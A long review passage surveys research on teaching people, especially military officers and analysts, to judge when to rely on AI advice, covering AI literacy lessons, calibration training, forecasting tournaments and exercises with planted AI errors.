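The experiment cannot show whether the lesson improved people's judgement or only made them more suspicious, because there is no correct answer to whether someone should give to a charity. The lesson group was persuaded less often in all three situations, including the charity appeal. Among those who paid, the lesson group gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot that pressed for money, which may mean the lesson helped them tell the two apart. But random assignment does not make the people who paid in the two groups comparable.

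### Lessons about where a model fails

Earlier researchers tried more specific lessons. In 2021 Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin found that people relied less on a model when they should not have after reading a short text explaining that models perform worse on data unlike what they have seen before. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions* (2022), by the same researchers, also covers teaching lay people about machine learning. In 2023 Morrill and Noetel tested a five-minute text on AI and, according to Puppart and Aru, reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Military courses aim for that combined result, but the Estonian students did not achieve it after reading a text of similar length. The earlier studies used simulated AI systems, whereas the Estonians may have had settled habits with ChatGPT.

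Some researchers go further and teach people the weaknesses of the system they are about to use, a method they call onboarding. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), software searched for groups of similar cases useful for deciding when to rely on the AI, described them in plain language and taught them to users. On images from a driving dataset, people and the AI each scored about 79% alone, but people using the AI without onboarding scored 77.2%. Onboarding raised their accuracy, while a comparison version did not raise it significantly. This suggests that the lessons about particular cases helped, not just practice at the task.

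The same method had no effect on multiple-choice knowledge questions, where people using the AI scored about 75% with or without the method. The AI was about 20 points better than people at these questions and already explained its answers. When a system is that much better at a task than its user, accepting nearly all its answers is close to the best policy, so a lesson can improve little.

People can like a lesson without fully understanding what it teaches. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), a tutorial taught people how a model spots deceptive writing. They called it useful, but some could not see why the model had picked out particular words.

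### Consultants who learned to write prompts

In the best-known experiment on this subject, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) divided 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group into three groups. One group worked without AI, another used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after a short overview of how to write prompts.

Some consultants received tasks that suited GPT-4, and those given the model, with or without prompt training, did much better than those without it. The others had to recommend which of a company's brands deserved investment. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong, because the spreadsheet alone suggested one answer but details in the interview notes changed it. About 84% of consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 alone and about 60% of those who also had prompt training.

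The trained group did worst on the task where the model failed. The ten-point gap between the two GPT-4 groups is only suggestive, because the 758 participants were divided among six combinations of task and group, with about 126 in each. Still, there was no sign that learning to write prompts protected anyone from the model's errors. Testing only on tasks that suited GPT-4 would not have revealed this possible problem with the training.

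### What a literacy test measures

A school might hope that a written test of AI literacy could replace such experiments. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) tried such a test in a US Navy programme for robotics warfare specialists, enlisted personnel who operate and maintain robots.

The researchers began with a published multiple-choice test. In a typical question, test-takers picked which of four research fields is part of AI. After the first class, the researchers dropped 17 questions as obscure, outdated or off topic. One was based on the assumption that people prove theorems better than AI does, and another on the assumption that people could unmask a chatbot by being ironic. The researchers then wrote 13 new questions on topics such as judging AI output and choosing the right tool.

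Neither version showed a significant gain after the course, although the trainees' scores on short quizzes in each unit rose sharply. The quizzes were identical before and after, so the trainees may partly have learned the answers to particular questions. They did worse on the literacy test's data questions after the course, which had given them practice in handling data but taught them little of the vocabulary.

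One of the new questions asked what the problem is with AI whose workings nobody can see. Many trainees answered that people may trust its decisions without question, which was incorrect according to the answer key. The researchers decided the answer was plausible and discarded the question.

The second class also entered a competition with practical AI tasks and scenario questions in naval settings. In one scenario, maintenance engineers' reports were too vague to train a model to predict landing-gear failures, and trainees had to say how this would affect the model. The table shows how well each kind of test score matched performance on the practical tasks, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

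| Practical task | Correlation with literacy test | Correlation with scenario questions |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining their choices in writing | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Choosing and labelling images to train a robot's recognition model | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collecting and organising a set of images | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The scenario questions that Bogart and colleagues prefer are a sensible idea, but these correlations come from ten people. In a group that small, a correlation of 0.43 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. The paper is also inconsistent about the task where the literacy test did better, which is written explanations in the text but collecting images in the figures.

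None of these tasks gave the trainees right and wrong recommendations to accept or reject. The course also left out its units on language models and decision support because they were less relevant to robots. The study therefore shows that a literacy score is a doubtful substitute for watching people work, but not whether the score predicts reliance.

In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, people with higher AI literacy checked the AI's advice more. Once the analysis accounted for this checking, literacy had no significant direct link to harmful over-reliance. Literacy might still help by making people check, but the researchers did not experimentally vary it, so the study can't establish that effect. The nine-country survey, in which deference to AI rose and then fell with knowledge, has the same limitation.

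### Which outcomes changed

Stated caution is probably the easiest of the three outcomes to change. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about the risks of using language models for health information moderately lowered people's trust (by 0.45 standard deviations) but did not make them more confident about when to rely on the AI.

| Study | Knowledge | Stated caution | Behaviour on wrong or weak material | Behaviour on good material |
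|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru, four-minute text | Rose, by students' own account | Confidence in answers unchanged | No clear change | Worse |
| Morrill and Noetel, five-minute text | Not reported here | Not reported here | Better | Better |
| Clerc and colleagues, two-hour workshop | Not tested | Attitudes barely changed | Better | No clear loss |
| Fan and colleagues, role-play | Rose, by participants' own account | Trust fell equally in both groups | Persuaded less often | No right answer to test |
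| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, prompt training | Not tested | Not tested | Apparently worse | Large gain from GPT-4, trained or not |
| Bogart and colleagues, Navy course | Rose on quizzes, not on the literacy test | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes*, risk messages | Not tested | Trust fell | Not tested | Not tested |

### Why a lesson may not change behaviour

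Like the on-screen warning in the Turkish trial, a general lesson does not identify which outputs are wrong. The psychologists Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked people to classify images with advice from an AI that became less accurate during the experiment. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a report from the psychologists' research centre in Germany, TRR 318. Pointing to particular signs of error seems more useful. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025) compared general tips with specific ones about spotting AI-generated images. The specific ones helped, according to the title of their paper, *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*.

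Skill with AI can also raise confidence faster than it improves judgement. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), people who rated their AI literacy higher were better at judging AI-generated videos, but they also overrated their performance more. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a similar result among ChatGPT users. An officer who has just learned to write good prompts may take a polished answer as proof that the prompt worked. The same could have happened to the trained consultants.

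Simply receiving advice has some of the same effect. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a staff retreat. In one of their two experiments, people randomly assigned to receive a plan from an AI became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

The researchers had deleted an important step from each AI plan. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss the step. In the other experiment, where people chose whether to ask for advice, this happened even though the screen reminded them that AI can make mistakes and that they should consider checking important information. Because the step was missing, they had nothing in particular to check, as with the alarm that never sounded in the simulated flights. A staff officer would have the same problem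 with an AI-drafted plan that omits a river crossing.

A record of bad advice may not be enough to make people cautious about an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an AI that kept giving bad advice still persuaded people 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answers. The figure fell to 21%, about chance level, only when people were very confident beforehand and had feedback that the AI was unhelpful.

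Some researchers have therefore built the check into the work instead of relying on people to remember a lesson. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who had to reflect as they used ChatGPT accepted 39.7% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 62.4% for students who used it freely. Both groups still often followed it when it was right. Unlike the four-minute text, the reflection mainly reduced reliance on wrong recommendations. Like the physicians' traffic light, though, it might not have helped after it was removed.

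## Calibration training in forecasting and intelligence analysis

General lessons about AI leave people to guess which answers to doubt. Some systems show a confidence percentage beside each answer, but this is useful only to people who know how often answers marked 90% are right. For more than forty years, psychologists have trained people to judge how likely an answer is to be right, usually one of their own, and armed forces and intelligence agencies have funded much of the research. The training usually lowers people's confidence in their judgments, but it is less clear that it helps them tell which ones are wrong.

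### Confidence and the Brier score

A person's probability estimates are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration in this sense is narrower than calibrated reliance because it concerns the estimates and not the decision to accept or reject advice. It can be assessed only over many judgments, since a single event can neither confirm nor refute a forecast of 70%.

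The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For N forecasts with stated probabilities f and outcomes o,

B = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose an AI displays 90% confidence in each of ten reports, and seven are right. A user who believes the 90% has a squared error of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each right report and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each wrong one, an average of 0.25. A user who has learned to read the AI's 90% as 70% has squared errors of 0.09 and 0.49, an average of 0.21. Someone without the AI's figure who said 50% every time would also average 0.25, so by this measure believing the AI was no better than having no figure.

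Researchers often split the score into three parts:

B = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

For the user who believed the 90%, this is 0.21 − 0 + 0.04. The uncertainty of 0.21 depends only on how often the reports are right (0.7 × 0.3), and the miscalibration of 0.04 is the squared gap between 90% and 70%. Reading the 90% as 70% removes the miscalibration, but discrimination stays at zero because all ten reports still get the same percentage. A user who could pick out the three wrong reports, and gave them 10% and the others 90%, would score 0.01.

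Correcting a stated 90% to 70% can still change what an officer does. An officer who needs only better-than-even odds will accept all ten reports at either figure. An officer who wants 80% before passing a report to the commander would accept all ten at 90% but check them at 70%. The officer could then find the three errors if there is an independent source to check against.

### Practice with feedback

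Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, had people answer 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and state how sure they were of each answer. After every session, they received detailed feedback on how their confidence compared with their accuracy. Their calibration improved a good deal, and nearly all of the improvement came from the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

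A teacher can give feedback by telling students which answers were right, or by showing them that they were right only 75% of the time when they said they were 90% sure. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal compared several kinds of feedback over four sessions of 55 forecasts each. They found that feedback on calibration improved calibration.

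The two Oregon researchers then tested whether knowing about overconfidence was enough to prevent it. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), a report for the US Navy, they gave 500 questions to three groups. Most questions asked which of two places had more people. The "experts" were the researchers themselves, two of their assistants and four other psychologists, all of whom had read the research on overconfidence. The trained group came from the earlier experiments and had finished training three to twelve months earlier.

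| | Untrained (12 people) | Trained (15) | Experts (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Average confidence minus right answers | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Miscalibration (0 is perfect) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (1 is ideal) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

All eight experts were underconfident. They knew that people tend to be overconfident, and they overcorrected so much that they were no better calibrated than people who had never heard of the problem.

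The trained group was the best calibrated, but it was no better than the untrained group at adjusting its confidence to the difficulty of a question. All three groups were too cautious on easy questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warned that the trained group may have been lucky, because the test happened to be about as hard as its training questions, and an easier or harder test might have made it look much worse. The groups were also small, and a third of the people who had been trained did not return for the test.

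### An hour of training in the forecasting tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence community, sponsored forecasting tournaments that led to much larger experiments. Teams competed to predict, for example, whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteer forecasters to receive either a short online training module or no training.

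The module took an hour or less. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates, use statistical models with care, revise forecasts as evidence came in and watch for common biases. In the first year, some forecasters instead learned to build scenarios and question assumptions, much as intelligence analysts already did. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reported the results for all four tournaments.

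| Tournament | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 (probability), 0.38 (scenarios) | 10%, 11% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The project used an older version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the usual value on yes-or-no questions. Always answering 50% scores 0.5 on this scale. The untrained forecasters did somewhat better than that, and the trained forecasters did somewhat better than the untrained ones.

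This is unusually good evidence for so short a course. Assignment was random, the questions were real, and each tournament measured performance over about nine months rather than just after the lesson. But the analysis included only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so if training affected who kept answering, the groups were no longer strictly comparable. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which analysed the first two years, also reports that participants were above average in intelligence and political knowledge.

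Part of the benefit came from trained forecasters returning to their questions more often. In the third year they made 4.3 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 for untrained forecasters. When forecasters named the principle they had used, the forecasts based on comparison with similar events were the most accurate. An officer could apply the same principle to an AI by asking how often it has been right about the same kind of vehicle in the same kind of terrain, if those results have been recorded.

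Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, examined how the training affected confidence in the first three tournaments. People working alone without training were 64.9% sure on average and right 60.7% of the time. With training they were 63.5% sure and right 61.5% of the time, so overconfidence fell from about four percentage points to two. In teams it fell from 2.8 points to 0.7. Most of the change came from lower confidence, but accuracy did not fall, so the training did not simply replace one error with another, as the invented course A did.

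Experience alone helped less. Forecasters saw their scores throughout the year, yet those in their third tournament were about as well calibrated as those in their first. When forecasters said they were completely certain, they were right only 84% of the time.

### When analysts are too cautious

The tournament forecasters were slightly overconfident, but working analysts may be underconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In the internal versions of their reports, the analysts rated the probability of each forecast from 0 to 10, and two outside experts later determined what had happened.

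The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is 0.240 for uncertainty, minus 0.182 for resolution, plus 0.016 for calibration error. The forecasts were therefore very good at distinguishing events that happened from events that did not. About 94% of them were on the right side of even odds. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suspected that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their judgments to sceptical managers and officials.

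The researchers removed most of this error without training anyone, by relabelling the analysts' scale so that 6 became 7.5, 7.5 became 9, and 9 became 10. The average gap between stated probability and actual frequency fell from 12.7 points to 4.6. They tested the correction on the same forecasts they had fitted it to, so it would probably do less well on new ones, and they advised other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying it. The relabelling also turns "nine in ten" into certainty, which a commander may take more literally than the analyst intended.

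Calibration training is impossible if analysts avoid numbers. In 1961 the officers who reviewed the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs put its chance of success at about 30%. The Joint Chiefs told President Kennedy in writing that it had a "fair chance", and he took this to mean the odds were good. Mandel and Barnes later translated phrases such as "likely" into numbers for some 2,000 forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. They found, as an earlier study had, that the forecasts were well calibrated but underconfident.

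A course that teaches humility could do harm if analysts already doubt themselves too much. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course that took three to four hours. In one exercise, analysts imagine choosing between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with the probability they have just stated. Those who prefer the wheel are too confident and should lower their stated probability. In another exercise, analysts assume they are wrong and explain why.

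Each test had two tasks about the populations of large cities. In one, analysts gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the right figure. Their ranges were far too narrow before the course and better afterwards. In the other, they judged statements true or false and said how sure they were. They were underconfident on this task before the course, and the course made them more so.

Averaged over both tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, but this was because the analysts were still overconfident on one task and underconfident on the other, and the two errors cancelled out. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had lowered confidence in general, without improving the analysts' sense of when they were right. They had no control group, and most analysts took the second test within days of the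 course, so the size of the change is uncertain. But Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, in *Categorical Confidence*, had suspected decades earlier that successful training of this kind mostly teaches people whether to raise or lower their stated confidence.

### Learning to read an AI's confidence

All these studies trained people to judge their own confidence, whereas *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct an AI's confidence. The 200 participants, recruited online, each watched 50 brief animations of coloured dots. After each animation, an AI named the colour with the most dots and displayed its confidence. The participant judged whether the AI was right and was immediately shown whether it was.

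The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so participants couldn't check the answer by eye and could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. The AI was right half the time in every condition, so accepting or rejecting all its answers would have scored 50%.

| Condition | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
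|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that was consistently overconfident or underconfident, and ended up doing as well as those with the standard AI. They came to accept more of the AI's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. In the standard condition, acceptance of right answers rose from 72% to 90%, while acceptance of wrong answers fell from 48% to 18%. The gap between the two rates grew from 24 to 72 percentage points, a far larger improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones than any of the short lessons on AI produced.

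Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. Participants had to discover that the AI was more likely to be wrong when it displayed high confidence. By the last ten trials they accepted, on average, 73% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones, but 44% of them never got reliably above chance, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. On average, those who didn't learn ended up ignoring the AI's confidence, while the successful learners interpreted it in reverse.

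Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple equation. If c is the AI's displayed confidence and v is the person's belief that the AI is right,

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much weight the person gives to its confidence. After every trial, both shift slightly in the direction that would have brought the person's belief closer to the result. In the overconfident condition, b fell from about 0.6 to −1.9 and w rose from about 0.5 to nearly 3. With this change, a participant who at the start took a displayed 60% to mean about a 70% chance that the AI was right would by the end take it to mean about a one in three chance. A course that only lowered trust would change only b. The participants also learned to pay more attention to differences in confidence, which let them tell good answers from bad.

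Several features of the experiment made this easier than it would be for a staff officer. The displayed confidence was so informative that a perfect observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. If an AI displayed 90% for every report, as in the earlier example, users could not tell from its confidence which reports were more likely to be right. The AI was also wrong in half the trials, so participants saw about 25 mistakes in nine minutes. An officer using a system that is right 95% of the time would need about 500 recommendations to see as many. Officers can often form their own view of the evidence, but participants could not. The experiment lasted one session and did not test retention or transfer.

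### Why staffs seldom learn the outcome

The experiment also depended on immediate feedback, and Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would be harder if feedback were late or missing. Weather forecasters, bridge players and racetrack bettors are among the few groups known to be well calibrated, and all of them soon learn whether they were right, whereas military staffs usually have to wait.

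Questions in the IARPA tournaments stayed open for 114 days on average, even though the organisers chose ones that would have clear answers within a reasonable time. A staff that receives AI assessments of an enemy's intentions may wait longer to learn whether they were right, and by then the officers who accepted them may have moved to other posts.

The outcome may also not show clearly whether a forecast was right. Mandel and Barnes found that about 20% of the Canadian forecasts with numbers had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the forecast was not precise enough. Professional analysts wrote these forecasts and tried to be specific, so the share is probably higher for paragraphs in an AI-written summary.

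Many outcomes never become known. A staff that rejects a recommended target rarely sends anyone to find out what was there. Acting on advice can also make it impossible to tell whether the advice was right. If an AI predicts an attack on a bridge and none comes after the commander reinforces it, the prediction may have been wrong, or the enemy may have seen the reinforcements and called off the attack.

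Intelligence organisations have rarely tried to overcome these problems. Mandel and Barnes note that these organisations seldom record how accurate their forecasts are, partly because analysts avoid expressing forecasts as numbers and nobody tracks the outcomes, and perhaps because managers fear what the record would reveal.

Without feedback, it is hard even to define good calibration. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that people who know how all their earlier forecasts turned out should expect to be well calibrated. People who don't can expect it only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose an officer gives a 70% chance to each of ten reports from the same informant. The reports may all be right or all be wrong, depending on whether the informant is honest. The officer's 70% could be reasonable even though it would match neither result.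 AI recommendations that all depend on one satellite image have the same problem.

### Logs and replayed cases

A headquarters can recover some of the missing feedback by keeping a log. For each recommendation, the log would record the AI's displayed confidence, the officer's own estimate, whether the officer accepted the advice, and when and how staff will determine the outcome. Predictions have to be specific enough to score, such as "Tanks will cross the northern bridge before 06:00 on Friday" rather than "the enemy may move north."

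Missing outcomes in such a log matter as much as recorded ones. If the AI made 100 recommendations at 90% confidence, and 45 of the 60 with known outcomes were right, it was right in 75% of the cases the staff could check. Its accuracy across all 100 could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, depending on how many of the other 40 were right. The checked cases are also unlikely to be typical, because staffs follow up targets they strike more than those they reject. The headquarters would learn more by picking some of the unknown cases at random, including rejected targets, and checking them with a drone flight or an afternoon of an analyst's time.

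A single officer's log is usually too short to be much use. An AI that was right 90% of the time would get seven or fewer right out of ten about once in 14 tries, so an officer who lowered the figure to 70% after ten reports might be correcting a fault that did not exist. Pooling the logs of a whole headquarters over several months would give a much more reliable figure. The staff could then show it beside the AI's own, much as Mandel and Barnes relabelled the analysts' scale. New officers could use it from their first day, although they would be relying on the display rather than their own skill.

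Replaying old cases with known answers would more closely match the conditions in which people learned to read the dot-counting AI. An instructor could give officers 200 archived reports with the AI's recommendation and confidence, have them accept or reject each recommendation, and tell them the correct answer immediately after each decision. After each block, the instructor would show how often the AI was right at each level of confidence and how often the officer accepted its correct and incorrect recommendations. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results suggest that much of the benefit would come after the first summary. If the archive contains too few AI mistakes, instructors can insert some.

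Archived cases can mislead because they come from events with known outcomes, which are probably the clearer ones. A language model's training data may also include the outcome, which would make the model look more accurate on archived cases than on new events. Instructors can avoid this second problem by using unpublished cases or events that happened after the model's training data ended.

The set should also include an AI that is more accurate than its displayed confidence suggests. The Canadian analysts practised with material that mostly warned against overconfidence, and they learned to lower their confidence even when it was already too low. Officers who practised only on an overconfident AI might likewise learn to discount every percentage they saw.

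## Military exercises with planted AI errors and verification drills

An instructor who plants a mistake in an AI's output knows the right answer and can tell officers within minutes whether they caught it, which is seldom possible in real staff work. Many writers on military education recommend such practice, but most of their publications are proposals. No armed force appears to have published a staff exercise that counted how many planted AI errors people caught. The closest examples are an Australian experiment with officer cadets and a lesson plan by a US Marine.

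### Australian cadets at a remote gun

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each clip a stranger appeared, carrying either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. The cadet could click to shoot or let the clip run out. The rules allowed cadets to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

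Some clips had labels like those that image-recognition software draws around people and objects. The researchers made some labels correct and others deliberately wrong. Neither kind had a statistically significant effect on how often cadets decided correctly.

Wrong labels did not mislead the cadets, but correct labels did not help them either, even though they needed help. For the sharper footage in one set of clips, the published estimates imply that cadets decided correctly about nine times in ten when the stranger had a rifle, but only about three times in ten when he had a camera and they should have held fire. A correct label could have prevented some of those shots.

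The estimates for the labels are imprecise. In the other set, the estimate for correct labels was 0.44 in log-odds with a standard error of 0.39, which is compatible with no effect or a large one. The researchers had also warned the cadets that the labels could be inaccurate, and they suspect that some cadets ignored the labels as a result. They could not test this because the study had no group without the warning.

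The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* also leaned towards rejecting the AI's advice. An exercise designer should therefore find out how trainees treat sound advice before deciding whether to show them a lot of bad advice.

### A Marine's red pen

In *Expert-Driven Development*, Morgan (2026), a staff sergeant at the Presidio of Monterey, set out a training package for Pentagon personnel. The package's two-hour introductory course includes an exercise called the Red Pen Review, which the lesson plan, *AI Fluency*, describes in detail.

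Students receive three polished documents that an AI wrote for a fictional battalion: a medal recommendation, a set of procedures for joining and leaving a company, and a paper recommending a digital training tracker. They have 15 minutes to mark everything they would question before signing, using a checklist that covers references, statistics, internal consistency, procedures and whether the writing has substance as well as style. The instructor then reviews the answers for ten minutes.

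The answer key lists five faults in each document. A student who finds three or four per document is doing well. Several faults are references or studies that the AI made up, which anyone can discover by looking them up. A harder one to find is that the joining procedures leave out medical and dental records, which only someone who knows how a Marine checks in to a unit would notice. This fault tests whether students catch the kind of omission that people missed in the simulated flights.

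The plan includes no results from an actual class and no count to support its warning that most students miss at least one invented reference. In the closing test, students name three of the course's six skills, give examples of tasks that AI does well and badly, and state the first step before using AI output. An instructor could learn much more by collecting the marked-up documents.

The scoring also does not penalize students for striking out sound passages. All three documents contain faults, and students gain credit for finding them, so a student who circled every line would get full marks. Morgan's material does list parts that students should leave alone, such as the format of the medal recommendation. An instructor could deduct a point for each of these that a student marks, and add a fourth document with no faults.

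The lesson contains some of the kinds of mistakes it trains students to find. Just before the review, students compare two AI-written award paragraphs, and the plan praises the one with specific figures, including 87 items of equipment and a 22% cut in repair times. Neither figure was in the request given to the AI. Unless an expert supplied them, the AI invented them, and the plan teaches students to admire the kind of detail that the review trains them to question. The plan also cites the experiment on Boston consultants as showing that "untrained users" did 19 points worse with AI, but that number matches the average for both groups that used GPT-4, one of which had prompt training. The material is also inconsistent about whether a cited Marine Corps order doesn't exist or only has the wrong revision letter.

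The exercise is still worthwhile, but a second person should verify the answer key, because an instructor who wrongly labels a statement as an error teaches the class to reject something true.

### Wargames where the errors were not planted

Other military classes and experiments have used AI without planting errors in its output. Small Wars Journal (2026) described a wargame in which students first had two hours of instruction on writing precise prompts and on when a human should override the AI. Their instructors had spent part of the previous week learning how to limit the AI's fabrications. That preparation is sensible, but it doesn't show who would have caught a fabrication that got through.

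Faculty in a planning class described in War on the Rocks tracked students' use of an AI tool through surveys and the vendor's usage records. Students used the tool most in the early steps of planning. Fewer used it later, and those who did reported better answers. These students may have become more skilled at using the tool, or students who disliked its answers may have stopped using it. Having students score a few answers of known quality would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

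Exercises can also use errors that AI systems make on their own. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported an experiment in which AI produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, though some of the plans would not have worked. Flawed plans like these would be good teaching material because they contain mistakes a real system makes in the job the students will do.

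### What the proposals ask for

The most developed proposal comes from Michael Hay, a research psychologist at an Army leadership centre, in an article for the Modern War Institute. He wants the Army to use AI in rotations at its combat training centres, where whole units fight mock battles, and in wargames at its schools. Experimenters would vary stress, fatigue, tempo and the way the AI presents its advice, then measure how leaders respond. The Army might find, for example, that a unit short of sleep accepts far more bad advice than a rested one, and would then know roughly when to worry about overreliance.

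Hay favors testing whole units because automation can change how a team talks. In NASA experiments he cites, crews using electronic checklists were more likely to follow wrong cues from their checklists than crews using paper ones, and they discussed less before deciding. An exercise that scores only the commander's final decision would miss changes in discussion. A recording of the staff's discussion would show whether anyone raised a doubt and how the others responded.

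He compares the skill he wants with navigating by map and compass when GPS fails. The comparison fits an AI that is switched off or jammed better than one that is wrong. A soldier with no GPS signal knows to take out the map, but nothing alerts a staff that a plausible report is false. Units need to practise both working without AI and catching its errors.

In *Change or Just Cheating?*, Devine and Graham (2026) propose that officers practise both with and without AI. Both are Army officers, and one is an instructor. They report seeing student papers with wrong citations and odd reasoning that looked sound at first. They also describe a prototype AI agent that helped students develop plans and then graded how well they had used it. Such a grade could reward students who asked the agent good questions but missed its mistakes.

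In *AI Wingman in the Classroom*, Cooper suggests having an AI set challenges for officers and criticise their work, with an instructor as final judge. He worries that students will learn to please the AI instead of thinking. Planted errors carry a similar risk, since students may learn which errors their instructor tends to plant. *Bias Vs. Bots* outlines an officer course built around a fictional operation in which information is disrupted and distorted. None of these proposals comes with a test of whether it works.

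### Three aids to critical thinking

A doctoral dissertation on AI in military cyber-intelligence comes closest to a controlled comparison. It divided 156 participants into four groups. Three used different aids to critical thinking: adversarial questioning, generating alternative scenarios, or help with reasoning about probabilities. The fourth was a control group. The tasks covered intercepted signals, imagery and public sources, with either more or less ambiguous evidence.

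Adversarial questioning, which presumably means arguing against the AI's conclusion, worked best. Accuracy was 13 percentage points higher than in the control group (1.30 standard deviations), and the benefit was greater when the evidence was ambiguous. The result needs to be replicated, because the effect is very large for a technique of this kind and the groups had about 39 people each, if they were equal in size.

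The result is hard to interpret without the AI's error rate. If the AI was wrong in half the cases, an aid that only made people more suspicious of it could have raised accuracy a lot. If it was wrong in one case in ten, the same gain would be much stronger evidence of better judgement. The result also doesn't show whether participants would keep questioning the AI once nobody asked them to.

The dissertation also reports 50 exercises in which one team attacked and another defended. Analysts and AI together detected 71% of attacks on average, compared with 46% for analysts alone and 39% for AI alone. If analysts and AI had missed attacks independently, together they would have caught about 67%, so most of the gain could come from having two different checkers. That gain would disappear if analysts looked only where the AI pointed. Detection rates also don't account for false alarms, so an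 analyst who reported everything as an attack would score 100%.

In a simulation from the same work, how easily errors spread between people predicted escalation better than the AI's accuracy did (a correlation of 0.60). The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it supports Hay's case for exercising a whole staff, because an analyst's mistake may do little harm if the next officer checks it.

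### How often to plant errors

Trainers have a practical reason to plant many errors, because a rare one may not come up in an afternoon. But the rate affects what trainees learn. Suppose a class learns a warning sign, such as a citation with no page number, that appears in 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of sound ones. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong,

share of flags that are real = 0.8p ÷ [0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)]

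| Of 1,000 outputs | 30% wrong (exercise) | 3% wrong (office) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and flagged | 240 | 24 |
| Sound but flagged | 70 | 97 |
| Share of flags that are real | 77% | 20% |
| Wrong and not flagged | 60 | 6 |

In the exercise, a trainee who rejects every flagged output and accepts the rest makes 870 right decisions, compared with 700 for someone who accepts everything. In the office, the same habit gives 897 right decisions, compared with 970 for accepting everything. The trainee has learned a real warning sign but does worse in the office by using it, at least if all mistakes count equally.

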